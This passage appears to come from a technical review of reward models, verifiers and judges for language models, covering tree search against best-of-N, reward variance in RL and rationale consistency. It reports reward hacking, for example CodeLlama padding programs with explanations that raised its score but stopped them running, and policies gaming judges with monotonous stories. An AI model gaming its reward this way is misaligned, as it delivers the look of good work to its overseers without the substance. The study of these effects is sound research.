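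They simulated the guide so that they could control its accuracy. For each program they computed a score $s$ from the known correct result, then returned $s$ with probability $\tau$ and $1-s$ otherwise. When correct programs have $s = 1$ and wrong ones $s = 0$, the pairwise accuracy of this guide is exactly $\tau$, counting ties as half. Re-ranking improved steadily as $\tau$ rose. Tree search did worse than re-ranking for $\tau$ up to 0.8, then improved sharply at 0.9 and began to outperform it. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower.

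The 90% threshold did not hold for real guides, even within the same study. GPT-3.5-Turbo, when it could see the result of running each program, ranked 90.0% of pairs correctly on Spider and 89.2% on Bird. With this guide, tree search solved 66.0% of Spider problems and re-ranking solved 67.0%; on Bird, they solved 22.7% and 22.3%. Only a perfect simulated guide gave tree search a statistically significant advantage over re-ranking, 76.2% to 71.0% on Spider.

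The likely reason is that the simulated errors were random and independent. A wrong program that got a high score by luck would probably get a low one the next time. A real guide tends to overrate similar programs for the same reason, and a search that extends a high-scoring program produces many similar ones. Chen and colleagues measured pairwise accuracy on a fixed set of programs, so their measurement could not capture this effect of search.

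### Tree search with a purpose-built PRM

The guides in that study were general language models, so a PRM trained to judge mathematical steps might have done better. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested this with one policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the PRM from the same family, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They used 23 sets of problems, ranging from grade-school arithmetic to the AIME, a difficult American competition. The table gives accuracy averaged over the sets, with each set counting equally:

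| Method | Accuracy | Tokens generated (best-of-8 = 1) | Solutions reaching a final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer in eight samples | 79.8% | 1.0 | 98.2% |
| Best-of-8, using the last step's score | 72.7% | 1.0 | 98.2% |
| Majority vote of eight | 71.4% | 1.0 | 98.2% |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 0.7 | 97.9% |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 2.3 | 98.2% |
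| Beam search, 4 prefixes (two versions) | 71.8–71.9% | 2.5–2.6 | 96.5–98.7% |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 10.9 | 97.8% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 8.0 | 52.7% |

No search method had a higher average accuracy than best-of-8, and most generated far more text. The exception was greedy search with six candidates, which used about a third fewer tokens than best-of-8 and was about one point less accurate. Raising the number of candidates from 6 to 20 did not help. Cinquin and colleagues also designed a method that keeps sampling candidates for a step until the expected gain in score no longer justifies sampling another, but it did not help either, reaching 71.4% at best.

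Best-first search did so badly mainly because nearly half of its runs never reached an answer. The search probably kept finding an untried short prefix that scored higher than the long one it had been extending. A bonus for longer prefixes raised accuracy only to 48.1%.

One set, MMLU-STEM, lowers the average for MCTS, which scored 31.7% on it while best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that set, MCTS averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%. MCTS also had the best accuracy on six of the 23 sets, more than any other method. The differences between best-of-8, beam search and MCTS were not statistically significant, so the study mainly shows that using eleven times as many tokens did not clearly improve accuracy.

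Cinquin and colleagues blame the process reward model (PRM). Its scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with final-answer correctness near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was also higher on GSM8K and MATH, which supplied the PRM's training problems, than on the other datasets.

Some of the fall with distance would occur even with a perfect forecaster, because the outcome is still uncertain early in a solution. If half of all prefixes led to a right answer 70% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, a guide that gave exactly these values would have a correlation of only 0.4 with the outcome. Finished solutions give better evidence that the PRM is weak, because their outcomes are already determined. When choosing among eight finished samples, the PRM picked a right answer for 72.7% of problems, although at least one sample was right for 79.8%.

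### Penalizing similar prefixes

If a guide overrates whole groups of similar prefixes, a search can protect itself by not keeping too many from the same group. Joo and Klabjan's "maximin" search changes how a beam search chooses the prefixes to keep. In place of the highest total score, it looks for the set with the highest value of

$$
\sum_i s_i - B\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} k_{ij}}
$$

where both sums run over the prefixes in the set, $s_i$ is the score of prefix $i$, and $k_{ij}$ is the similarity of prefixes $i$ and $j$, computed from the PRM's internal states. Each prefix has a similarity of 1 with itself. The constant $B$ reflects how large the guide's errors might be. If errors vary smoothly, so that similar prefixes have similar errors, the penalty is the largest total error the set could have.

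For example, suppose a search can keep two prefixes. Two near-copies score 0.90 and 0.88 and have a similarity of 0.95. A different approach scores 0.80 and has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. With $B = 0.3$, the two near-copies have a total value of 1.78 − 0.59 = 1.19. The higher-scoring near-copy and the different approach have a total value of 1.70 − 0.44 = 1.26, so the search keeps those two.

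Joo and Klabjan tested the method with two small policies and a PRM with 1.5 billion parameters. On MATH-500, the accuracies were:

| Policy | N | Best-of-N | Ordinary beam search | Penalized beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

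The experiments also used GSM8K and the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, for 16 comparisons in all. Ordinary PRM-guided beam search beat best-of-N in five of the 16 and lost in nine. Penalized search won eleven and tied five. Which prefixes a search keeps can therefore decide whether it beats best-of-N, even with the same policy and PRM.

Joo and Klabjan report that the penalty improves PRM-guided search by 17–35% on average, but averaging the relative gains in their results table gives 3–28%. Even those percentages depend heavily on the AIME sets, which have 30 problems each, so solving two or three more can double a low score. The average gain over ordinary beam search is between 1.3 and 4.0 percentage points.

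Another test added random noise to the PRM's scores on 100 MATH-500 problems. With a standard deviation of 1, accuracy fell by 12.7% for ordinary beam search and 1.4% for penalized search, compared with the same method without added noise. With a standard deviation of 3, it fell by 16.9% and 5.4%. If this PRM's scores lie between 0 and 1, as is common, noise of that size makes the ranking close to random. In that case, much of both methods' accuracy must come from the policy rather than the PRM.

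### Going back a step

Greedy and beam search can't return to a prefix they have dropped. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) study what a search gains from being able to do so. They want to sample the policy's outputs with each output's probability weighted by how good it is. For right-or-wrong tasks, this means sampling only the right outputs and keeping their relative probabilities unchanged. With exact values, the developer can do this easily by multiplying the policy's probability for each candidate by the candidate's value at each step, then sampling in proportion to the results.

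Small errors in the values can badly skew this method's outputs when they are long. In one of the paper's examples, a policy writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and a string is correct if it contains no c. Suppose the guide is exact except that it overrates every prefix ending in "a" by 10%. The sampler then writes "a" 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In a string of ten letters, this makes almost no difference. In a string of 10,000 letters, the number of a's centres on 5,238 instead of 5,000, and since the standard deviation is about 50, the two distributions hardly overlap. Every string is still correct, but the outputs are less varied.

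In a second example, the guide's score for a prefix doesn't depend on the newest step. All candidates for the next step therefore get the same score, and the guide can't help choose between them. Once the policy has written another step, the score reflects whether the previous one was good, so a procedure that can backtrack can use it to revise the earlier choice.

Their algorithm, VGB, moves through the tree of prefixes at random. From the current prefix it can go forward to any next step, with a weight equal to the policy's probability for that step times the guide's score for the new prefix. It can also delete the latest step, with a weight equal to the guide's score for the current prefix. (At each turn it also stays where it is with probability one half, for technical reasons.)

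Suppose the policy gives two next steps a probability of 0.5 each, and the guide scores them 0.6 and 0.2. Multiplying probability by score gives forward weights of 0.3 and 0.1, totaling 0.4. If the guide also scores the current prefix 0.4, its scores are consistent and the algorithm moves back half the time. If the guide overrates the current prefix at 0.8, the algorithm moves back two-thirds of the time. The algorithm visits an overrated prefix more often but is also more likely to move back from it, and in the long run these effects cancel for finished outputs.

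The cancellation is exact if the developer can check finished outputs and the guide's scores are within some constant factor of the true values everywhere. The guide can then be wrong by a factor of two at every step without the errors growing with length. However, doubling the length of the output multiplies the work by about eight in the basic version, or about four with a known improvement. If the guide is accurate only on average, the guarantee is weaker and the bound on the work grows much faster with length.

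Rohatgi and colleagues ran only small tests. In one, a language model completed strings of 32 brackets, and no version of two standard step-by-step methods was better than VGB on both accuracy and variety. In another, Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the correct distribution of test-case lengths more closely than sampling without backtracking, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2, but the two methods were about equal on the other measures. These results support the theory, but they don't show that backtracking is worth the extra computation on long reasoning problems.

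### Revising a finished output

Search can also work on whole outputs. In *revision*, a verifier either accepts a finished output or returns comments, which the policy uses to write a new version. The verifier must therefore both determine when to stop and help the policy improve.

Let $p$ be the chance that the current output is right, $b$ the chance that a revision spoils a right output, and $g$ the chance that it fixes a wrong one. After one round of judging and revising, the chance of a right output is

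$$
p' = p - p\,(1-\text{TPR})\,b + (1-p)(1-\text{FPR})\,g
$$

Useful comments raise $g$, while accurate decisions about which outputs to accept raise the TPR and lower the FPR. The second term matters more when $p$ is high, because a strong policy produces more correct outputs that revision can spoil. With $b = 0.3$ and $g = 0.2$, a verifier that rejects everything raises a weak policy's success rate from 20% to 30% but lowers a strong policy's from 75% to 57.5%.

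Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, measured the two abilities separately. They used 100 tasks in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams in LaTeX documents. Each task was to make a visible change to an existing drawing, such as removing the teeth from a shark. No program can reliably check the result, so eight people rated the edits. The policies were Qwen3-VL-30B, which made 20 to 24 perfect edits on the first attempt, and Gemini 3 Flash, which made about 75. Each run allowed up to five attempts.

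The best verifier at recognizing perfect edits was Gemini judging its own edits from both the code and the image, with an ordinary F1 of 81.5%. It accepted 95.2% of perfect edits, but only 71.2% of the edits it accepted were perfect. The F1 overstates how well it separates perfect edits from imperfect ones, because a more elaborate verifier in the same study reached 75.1% on Gemini's edits by accepting all of them.

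The verifier that judged Qwen's edits most accurately helped Qwen less than the other two did. Gemini's F1 was 77.8% when it judged from the image alone and 68.0% when it judged from the code alone. But the image-only verifier added 11 perfect edits, while the two versions that could read the code added 16 and 17. Comments based on the code may have made it easier for Qwen to find the lines to change.

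Two artificial verifiers separate the effects further. One always returned feedback that the change had not been made, with a request to make it. This helped Qwen about as much as Qwen's own feedback did, but it made Gemini's results worse, as the formula predicts. The other gave no comments, only a score for how closely the new image resembled images that people had rated perfect. With this second verifier, Gemini reached up to 85 perfect edits, whereas it gained only about two when it judged its own images. Qwen gained about two with the second verifier. Qwen, the weaker policy, therefore needed comments, while Gemini mostly needed a signal to stop. A developer couldn't use the second verifier, because it requires examples of the right result.

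Reux and colleagues also read 138 cases in which the policy had received comments. The comments that led to perfect edits located the problem, explained what to change, covered everything that was wrong and kept to the original instruction. Many accurate comments failed because they were vague or incomplete, or because the policy did not follow them.

Chen and colleagues had found similar problems with revision in their 2024 study. With their best guide for Spider, re-ranking got 37 queries right that revision got wrong. In 15 of these, revision had found a correct query and then replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher.

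They also found a clear case of over-optimization on GSM8K. When CodeLlama-13B judged its own programs, revision solved 10.2% of the problems, while a single attempt without revision solved 39.4%. The model had added English explanations to its programs. These raised the score, probably because they shared words with the problem, but they also stopped the programs from running. Scoring any program that would not run as zero, and showing the judge the results of the others, raised accuracy to 42.2%.

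### Where step-by-step guidance helps

Li and colleagues report a case in which choosing single steps did help. Their 8-billion-parameter agent solved 46.2% of the easiest questions in GAIA, a test of research tasks that require tools. When the agent proposed five actions at each step and a guide chose one, it solved 56.2% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the guide and 48.7% with GPT-4.1. Judging from the percentages, there were about 39 questions, so the larger gain is about four questions.

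Both guides were better at the task than the agent. On the same questions, Claude solved 76.9% by itself and GPT-4.1 solved 56.4%. A guide that much stronger can recognize a good action that the agent wouldn't have chosen. In Cinquin and colleagues' study, by contrast, the policy and the PRM were the same size and came from the same family. Still, a developer who can afford to run Claude at every step might do better to give it the whole task.

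The guide can also have information that the policy lacked when it wrote the step, such as the result of running a program. With this information, GPT-3.5's pairwise accuracy on Spider rose from 67.0% to 90.0%, and tree search improved from 56.2% to 66.0%. But re-ranking finished outputs improved almost as much, from 58.3% to 67.0%, so better information alone doesn't give search an advantage.

Search has a clearer advantage when the policy often writes a good next step but rarely gets a whole solution right. Suppose a task has ten decisive steps and the policy gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is correct is only 6%. Suppose a greedy search instead compares four candidates at each step, and the guide picks a correct candidate 90% of the time when there is one. The search gets each step right 84%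 of the time and the whole task right 18% of the time, while generating a sixteenth as much text as the 64 attempts. If the policy gets each step right 95% of the time, eight complete attempts almost always include a correct one, so search would help little.

Results on the hardest problems in Cinquin and colleagues' study fit this pattern. On AIME 2024, one version of beam search solved 30.0% of the problems, while eight independent samples contained a right answer for only 23.3%. On AIME 2025, MCTS solved 23.3%, and the eight samples contained a right answer for 20.0%. This evidence is weak because the differences amount to two problems and one problem, and both searches generated more text than the eight samples. In Joo and Klabjan's tests, ordinary beam search beat best-of-N on all four datasets only when it used both the weaker policy, Phi-3.5-mini, and the larger budget.

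Whether a search can backtrack also depends on the task. A policy can delete a line of algebra without consequence, so MCTS and VGB can return to any earlier prefix. When an agent can't undo its actions, a guide has to compare the proposed actions before the agent takes one, as in Li and colleagues' test. Such tasks may also have many more decisive steps than mathematics.

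## Training a model on the scores

In selection and search, a reward model's scores determine which outputs are kept. In reinforcement learning (RL), they also determine how far each update moves the policy, so both the order of the scores and the size of the gaps between them matter.

### How scores become updates

Most RL for language models uses *policy-gradient* methods, in which the strength of an update depends on how far a response's score is from a baseline. In one of these methods, RLOO, the policy generates two or more responses to each prompt, and the baseline for each response is the average score of the others.

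If two responses score 0.90 and 0.50, they differ from their baselines by +0.40 and −0.40. If they score 0.90 and 0.89, the differences are +0.01 and −0.01. The same response scores higher in both cases, but the second update is 40 times weaker. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the updates, because the baselines also rise by 5.

Now suppose that two reward models score the four possible responses to a prompt:

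| Response | How often the policy writes it | Scores with wide gaps | Scores with narrow gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 40% | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| C | 30% | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| D | about once in a million | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reward variance | | 0.096 | 0.00006 |

Both models rank the responses identically and use the same range of scores, so they have the same pairwise accuracy, and best-of-N would return the same response with either. But in the narrow-gap model, nearly all of that range lies between the other three responses and one that the policy almost never writes. The gaps among those three are 40 times smaller than in the other model, so the policy would learn to prefer A about 40 times more slowly.

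### Reward variance

The last row of the table gives the quantity that Razin and colleagues propose measuring alongside accuracy. *Reward variance* is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's own responses to one prompt:

$$
\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]
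$$

Here $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average score on prompt $x$, and $y$ and $y'$ are two independent responses. Reward variance is therefore half the average squared gap between the scores of two responses, and the same gap sets the size of an RLOO update with two samples. The variance depends on which responses the policy tends to write, so the same reward model has a different variance for each policy.

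When the variance is low, the training objective is flat: small changes to the policy's parameters barely change its average score, so the gradient gives little direction. Razin and colleagues prove that training can't quickly leave such a region either, because the higher derivatives shrink along with the gradient. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

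$$
\big(\text{average reward variance under the starting policy}\big)^{-1/3}
$$

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result holds for both the true reward and the reward model's own score, and it covers policies that write text token by token, as language models do. It is only a lower bound, so high variance does not guarantee fast training. The proof also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small update steps, whereas in real training, gradients are estimated from a few samples.

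Two further theorems, on accuracy and the choice of policy, assume a *tabular* policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every complete response, so learning about one response reveals nothing about similar ones. For any such starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one with which training raises it quickly. The inaccurate model gives one good response a high score and ranks all the others in the wrong order, with scores close to zero. If there are 1,000 possible responses, it ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly, but training moves the policy straight towards the good response. How long this takes depends on how often the starting policy produces that response.

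The other theorem shows that the best reward model can depend on the policy. Suppose a problem has a good algebraic solution and a good geometric one, and one policy can produce only the algebraic solution while another can produce only the geometric one. If a reward model gives a high score only to the algebraic solution, its scores have high variance for the first policy, which sometimes writes that solution. Nearly every response from the second policy gets the same low score, so training makes little progress. A reward model that gives a high score only to the geometric solution has the opposite effect.

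These results do not mean that accuracy is a disadvantage. Razin and colleagues prove that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly.

### An experiment with a perfectly accurate reward model

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, provided the ground-truth scores. They trained five reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts whose pairs came from the policy itself. They also built an artificial reward model that was perfectly accurate but low-variance by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which preserves the ranking of responses to each prompt.

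| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy training pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Variances are comparable only if the scores are on the same scale, since doubling every score quadruples the variance. Razin and colleagues therefore shifted and rescaled each reward model's scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. This makes the total variance 1, so the reward variance is roughly the share that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. For ArmoRM, that is about a quarter, and the other three quarters come from differences between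 prompts, which an RLOO update subtracts out.

The perfectly accurate model with a variance of 0.111 improved the policy much more slowly than the model with 66.0% on-policy accuracy and a variance of 0.630. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the less accurate models raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself did.

Razin and colleagues also calculated how closely each property went with the increase in the true reward after one pass through the prompts:

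| Property of the reward model | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.28 | 0.20 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.51 | −0.54 |
| Variance averaged with both accuracies | 0.94 | 0.83 |

These correlations come from only six reward models, too few for any of the Spearman figures to be statistically significant. One of the six, the artificial model, has a large effect on the results. Variance and on-policy accuracy rank the five ordinary models identically, so only the artificial model separates the two properties, and nobody would build one like it for practical use. The comparison with ArmoRM is more natural evidence that variance matters in its own right.

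A developer who chose from the table of reward models by off-policy accuracy, which most benchmarks measure, would pick the ordinary model with the lowest variance and the lowest on-policy accuracy. Razin and colleagues found that models of this type trained the policy poorly and tended to cause over-optimization, often called *reward hacking*.

Accuracy matters more as training continues. With a less accurate reward model, the true reward levels off sooner and may fall. A more accurate reward model also usually lets the policy reach a given true reward with less drift from its starting point. High variance therefore helps mainly in short runs, but developers often keep runs short, with only a few passes through the prompts, to avoid over-optimization.

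High variance can't make up for poor accuracy. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The lowest-scoring model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest increase in the reward it assigned, but not the largest increase in the true reward. The reward model that most improved the true reward differed between policies, as the theory predicts, and was not always the most accurate one.

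Multiplying all the scores by a constant to raise their variance did not change the pattern of results in preliminary tests by Razin and colleagues. Scaling would widen the gaps in the example, but it would also widen gaps on other prompts that are already large enough. Razin and colleagues add that when the variance is low, a gradient estimated from a few samples may be mostly noise, which scaling amplifies too.

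GRPO, another common policy-gradient method, divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation. This would remove nearly all the difference between the two reward models in the example, but it would also magnify meaningless differences between equally good responses. Razin and colleagues used GRPO only to repeat the comparison of public reward models. They tested the perfectly accurate model without it, so that test doesn't show how much low variance would matter under GRPO.

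### Errors that harm training and errors that help

Variance summarizes all the scores for a prompt in one number. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, ask instead what happens when the score of a particular response is wrong. In the simplest version of their model, each response has a *logit*, a number that determines its probability relative to the others. Under policy-gradient training, the logit of response $y$ changes at the rate

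$$
\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)
$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the current probability of the response and $\bar r$ is the policy's current average score. A response gains ground if it scores above average, but a rare response gains slowly even if its score is excellent.

Two kinds of error are usually *benign*. If a poor response gets the wrong score but still scores below the starting policy's average, training still makes that response less likely. If the starting policy almost never generates a response, a wrong score for it has almost no effect on training.

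The *harmful* errors include scoring a bad response above the best one, the familiar cause of reward hacking. Shang and colleagues add that a bad response with a middling score can delay training if the starting policy writes it more often than the best response, even though the best response still ranks first.

The same delay can occur when a middling response gets the score it deserves. Suppose that the best response to a prompt deserves a score of 1, a middling one deserves 0.8, and 79 bad ones deserve −1. (Shang and colleagues use the same three scores in a simulation.) The policy writes the middling response 20% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, so its average score is −0.62. The logits of the best and the middling response then grow at the rates

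$$
0.01\times(1+0.62)=0.016, \qquad 0.20\times(0.8+0.62)=0.284
$$

The logit of the middling response grows almost 18 times as fast as that of the best response because the policy writes the middling response 20 times as often. The middling response gains so much probability that the best response becomes less likely at first, despite having the highest score. Once the policy writes the middling response 99% of the time and the others about equally often, the average score is close to 0.8, and the logit of the best response grows about 600 times more slowly than it did at the start.

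If the reward model wrongly scores the middling response at −1, the best response is the only one above average, and training moves towards it from the beginning. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by this *beneficial* error can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough under the starting policy.

Whether a developer would want this error depends on the goal. With correct scores, the policy quickly reaches a true reward of about 0.8 and then stalls. With the error, it improves more slowly at first but gets close to 1 much sooner. The example also shows that higher reward variance doesn't always get the policy to the best response sooner. Under the starting policy, the variance is 0.54 for the correct scores and 0.04 for the scores with the error.

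The simple formula assumes that making one response more likely has no direct effect on the logits of the others, but in a language model the logits of similar responses tend to rise and fall together. Shang and colleagues show that a middling response need not trap the policy if its internal representation is similar enough to the best response's. If the representations point in opposing directions, the delay gets longer and the policy may never reach the best response. A solution that is correct except for its last line might therefore help a policy reach the fully correct one, while a safe but vague answer might not.

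To test the idea, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. One scoring rule gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave one point for satisfying both and nothing otherwise. When the policy already satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, half points could lead it to learn only the easier one, while all-or-nothing scoring could lead it to learn both. In some of these uneven cases, however, the policy learned both constraints quickly with half points and failed with all-or-nothing scoring. When the two constraints were about equally difficult at the start, both rules tended to work.

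### Harm-aware accuracy

A benchmark could in principle ignore errors that don't affect training. Shang and colleagues' *harm-aware accuracy* works like best-of-K accuracy, except that an item also passes if every rejected response scores below the average for the policy's own responses to that prompt. Suppose that average is 0.5. If the preferred response scores 0.2 and the rejected one scores 0.3, they are in the wrong order, but the item passes because training would make both less likely. If they scored 0.6 and 0.7 instead, the item would fail.

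This correction can be too lenient. If the preferred response in the example is the best one available, a score of 0.2 discourages the response the policy should learn. With the correction, a reward model that scored every test response below the policy's average would pass every item.

Shang and colleagues compared the two measures by training four policies, with between 1 and 3 billion parameters, on each of 13 reward models. ArmoRM again stood in for the truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually correlated more strongly with the policy's improvement than ordinary accuracy did. It also usually had lower *regret*, which is the share of the best possible improvement that a developer loses by choosing the reward model that scores highest on the measure. They found similar trends with other prompts, a different stand-in for the truth, and a GPT model judging the trained policies.

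Even so, none of the correlations reached 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to be about 0.56 to be statistically significant, so harm-aware accuracy did not reliably predict the best reward model for any of the four policies. Giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to write did not consistently help either. The correlations may be weak partly because ArmoRM, which stood in for the truth, did little better than chance on RM-Bench's maths and code pairs. But results were similar with other judges, which suggests that this is not the main reason.

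### Judges that reason before deciding

Generative reward models often write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which tends to improve their accuracy on fixed test sets. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether this reasoning also makes the models more useful for training a policy to write short stories.

A 32-billion-parameter "Gold" judge learned to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. On held-out pairs, it agreed with the votes 79% of the time. The Gold judge then labelled the pairs used to train smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. *Answer-Only* judges learned to give a verdict immediately by imitating the labels. *Thinking* judges wrote out their reasoning first and were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict.

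The researchers used these judges to train policies with *online DPO*. The policy repeatedly writes two stories, the judge picks one, and an update makes the chosen story more likely relative to the other. The judge compared the stories in both orders, and the trainer discarded pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out. The Gold judge rated the policies throughout training on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

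Thinking judges were more accurate than Answer-Only judges of every size on the fixed test set. As trainers, they did worse in seven of eight comparisons:

| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-Only lead in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
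| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead of 126 points corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of comparisons. Each result comes from a single training run, so another run might give a different lead.

Training a judge for longer could also make it more accurate but less useful. A 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge reached 79.2% accuracy after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better policy. In another run, a Thinking judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the policy's Gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

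Narrow score gaps can't explain these results directly, because online DPO uses only the judge's choice, not a score. Raychev and colleagues suggest two other possible explanations. Two judges with the same error rate can make their mistakes on different pairs, and some pairs affect the policy more than others. Judges also differ in how often they contradict themselves when the order of the responses changes, and this affects which pairs remain for training. The study did not measure either effect.

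Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best judge was the 14-billion-parameter Answer-Only model. In a curve fitted to all 16 runs, each doubling of judge size was associated with a gain of 136 Elo points for Answer-Only judges and 116 for Thinking judges. The pattern was less regular for Thinking judges, where the 8-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed the 14-billion-parameter one.

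The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The Gold judge is itself an Answer-Only model from the same family, so it may share preferences with the Answer-Only judges. When Raychev and colleagues had a different Qwen model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from policies trained by Answer-Only judges in 42 pairs, too close to half to confirm the advantage. Policies could also earn high Gold ratings with monotonous writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best Answer-Only policy began with the same line.

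### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

The weakness of Thinking judges may come from training that rewarded correct verdicts but never checked the reasoning. A judge could then rely on shortcuts that work on the training pairs but fail on what the policy writes later. Raychev and colleagues raise this as an untested hypothesis. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for it by comparing judges' stated reasons with those of human experts.

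In one of their examples, a user asks for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a 100-character limit. The human expert preferred response B and gave four reasons, including that A never names the game and exceeds the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose B. o3's reasons matched three of the expert's four, while o3-mini's matched none. o3-mini praised B for its emoji and for a heading that described the ads as under 100 characters, without checking their length.

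The two verdicts count equally on a fixed test, but during training a policy could learn to score well with a judge like o3-mini by adding the heading and ignoring the limit.

Wang and colleagues define *rationale consistency* as the average share of the human reasons that a judge also gives. Another language model matches the reasons, and each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so a single vague statement can't earn credit several times. Across 19 language models, rationale consistency generally rose with accuracy, but o3-mini's was almost half that of o3 although their accuracy was similar. Even the best models reached only about 40%. A judge with low rationale consistency may have given valid reasons that the expert left out, and high consistency doesn't prove that the stated reasons produced the verdict.

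Wang and colleagues trained generative reward models with RL in two ways. The first rewarded only correct verdicts. The second multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for how well the model's reasons matched those given by humans, with extra credit for listing matching reasons early. Rewarding the reasons alone did not work, because the model's verdicts stopped agreeing with its reasoning.

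Training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency from 25.1% to 21.1%, while the combined reward raised it to 37.2%. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% under verdict-only training and fell to almost zero under the combined reward.

The researchers then used both reward models to train the same policy, and tested the results on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult open-ended requests:

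| Training of the policy | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 12.6% | 41.1% |
| Reward model trained on verdicts alone | 19.1% | 62.0% |
| Reward model trained on verdicts and reasons | 21.2% | 69.1% |

The gain on creative writing is well outside the margin of error, but the gain on hard prompts is not. Better reasoning may explain the improvement, but the reward model trained on reasons was also more accurate on fixed tests. It scored 87.1% against 84.9% on RM-Bench, and 82.0% against 75.7% on JudgeBench, a test of difficult knowledge and reasoning questions. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of better reasons and more accurate verdicts. Separating them would require two reward models that are equally accurate on the policy's own outputs but differ in rationale consistency.

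## Checking benchmarks against results in use

Developers use a reward model's benchmark score mainly to predict how well it will select outputs or train a policy. To test this prediction directly, researchers can score a set of reward models on the benchmark, use each one to select a policy's outputs or to train the policy, and measure the true quality of the results, changing only the reward model between runs. The correlation between scores and results shows how far a developer could rely on the benchmark and skip the expensive runs.

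### What can distort the correlation

Training a policy with each reward model takes a lot of compute, so most studies that do this compare only a few reward models. With nine, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95.

The correlation between benchmark scores and results in use also depends on how much the reward models differ in quality. If they are all about equally good, random differences between runs can hide a real relationship. Adding a few terrible ones raises the correlation, even if the benchmark ranks the decent ones at random, because almost any benchmark gives terrible reward models low scores.

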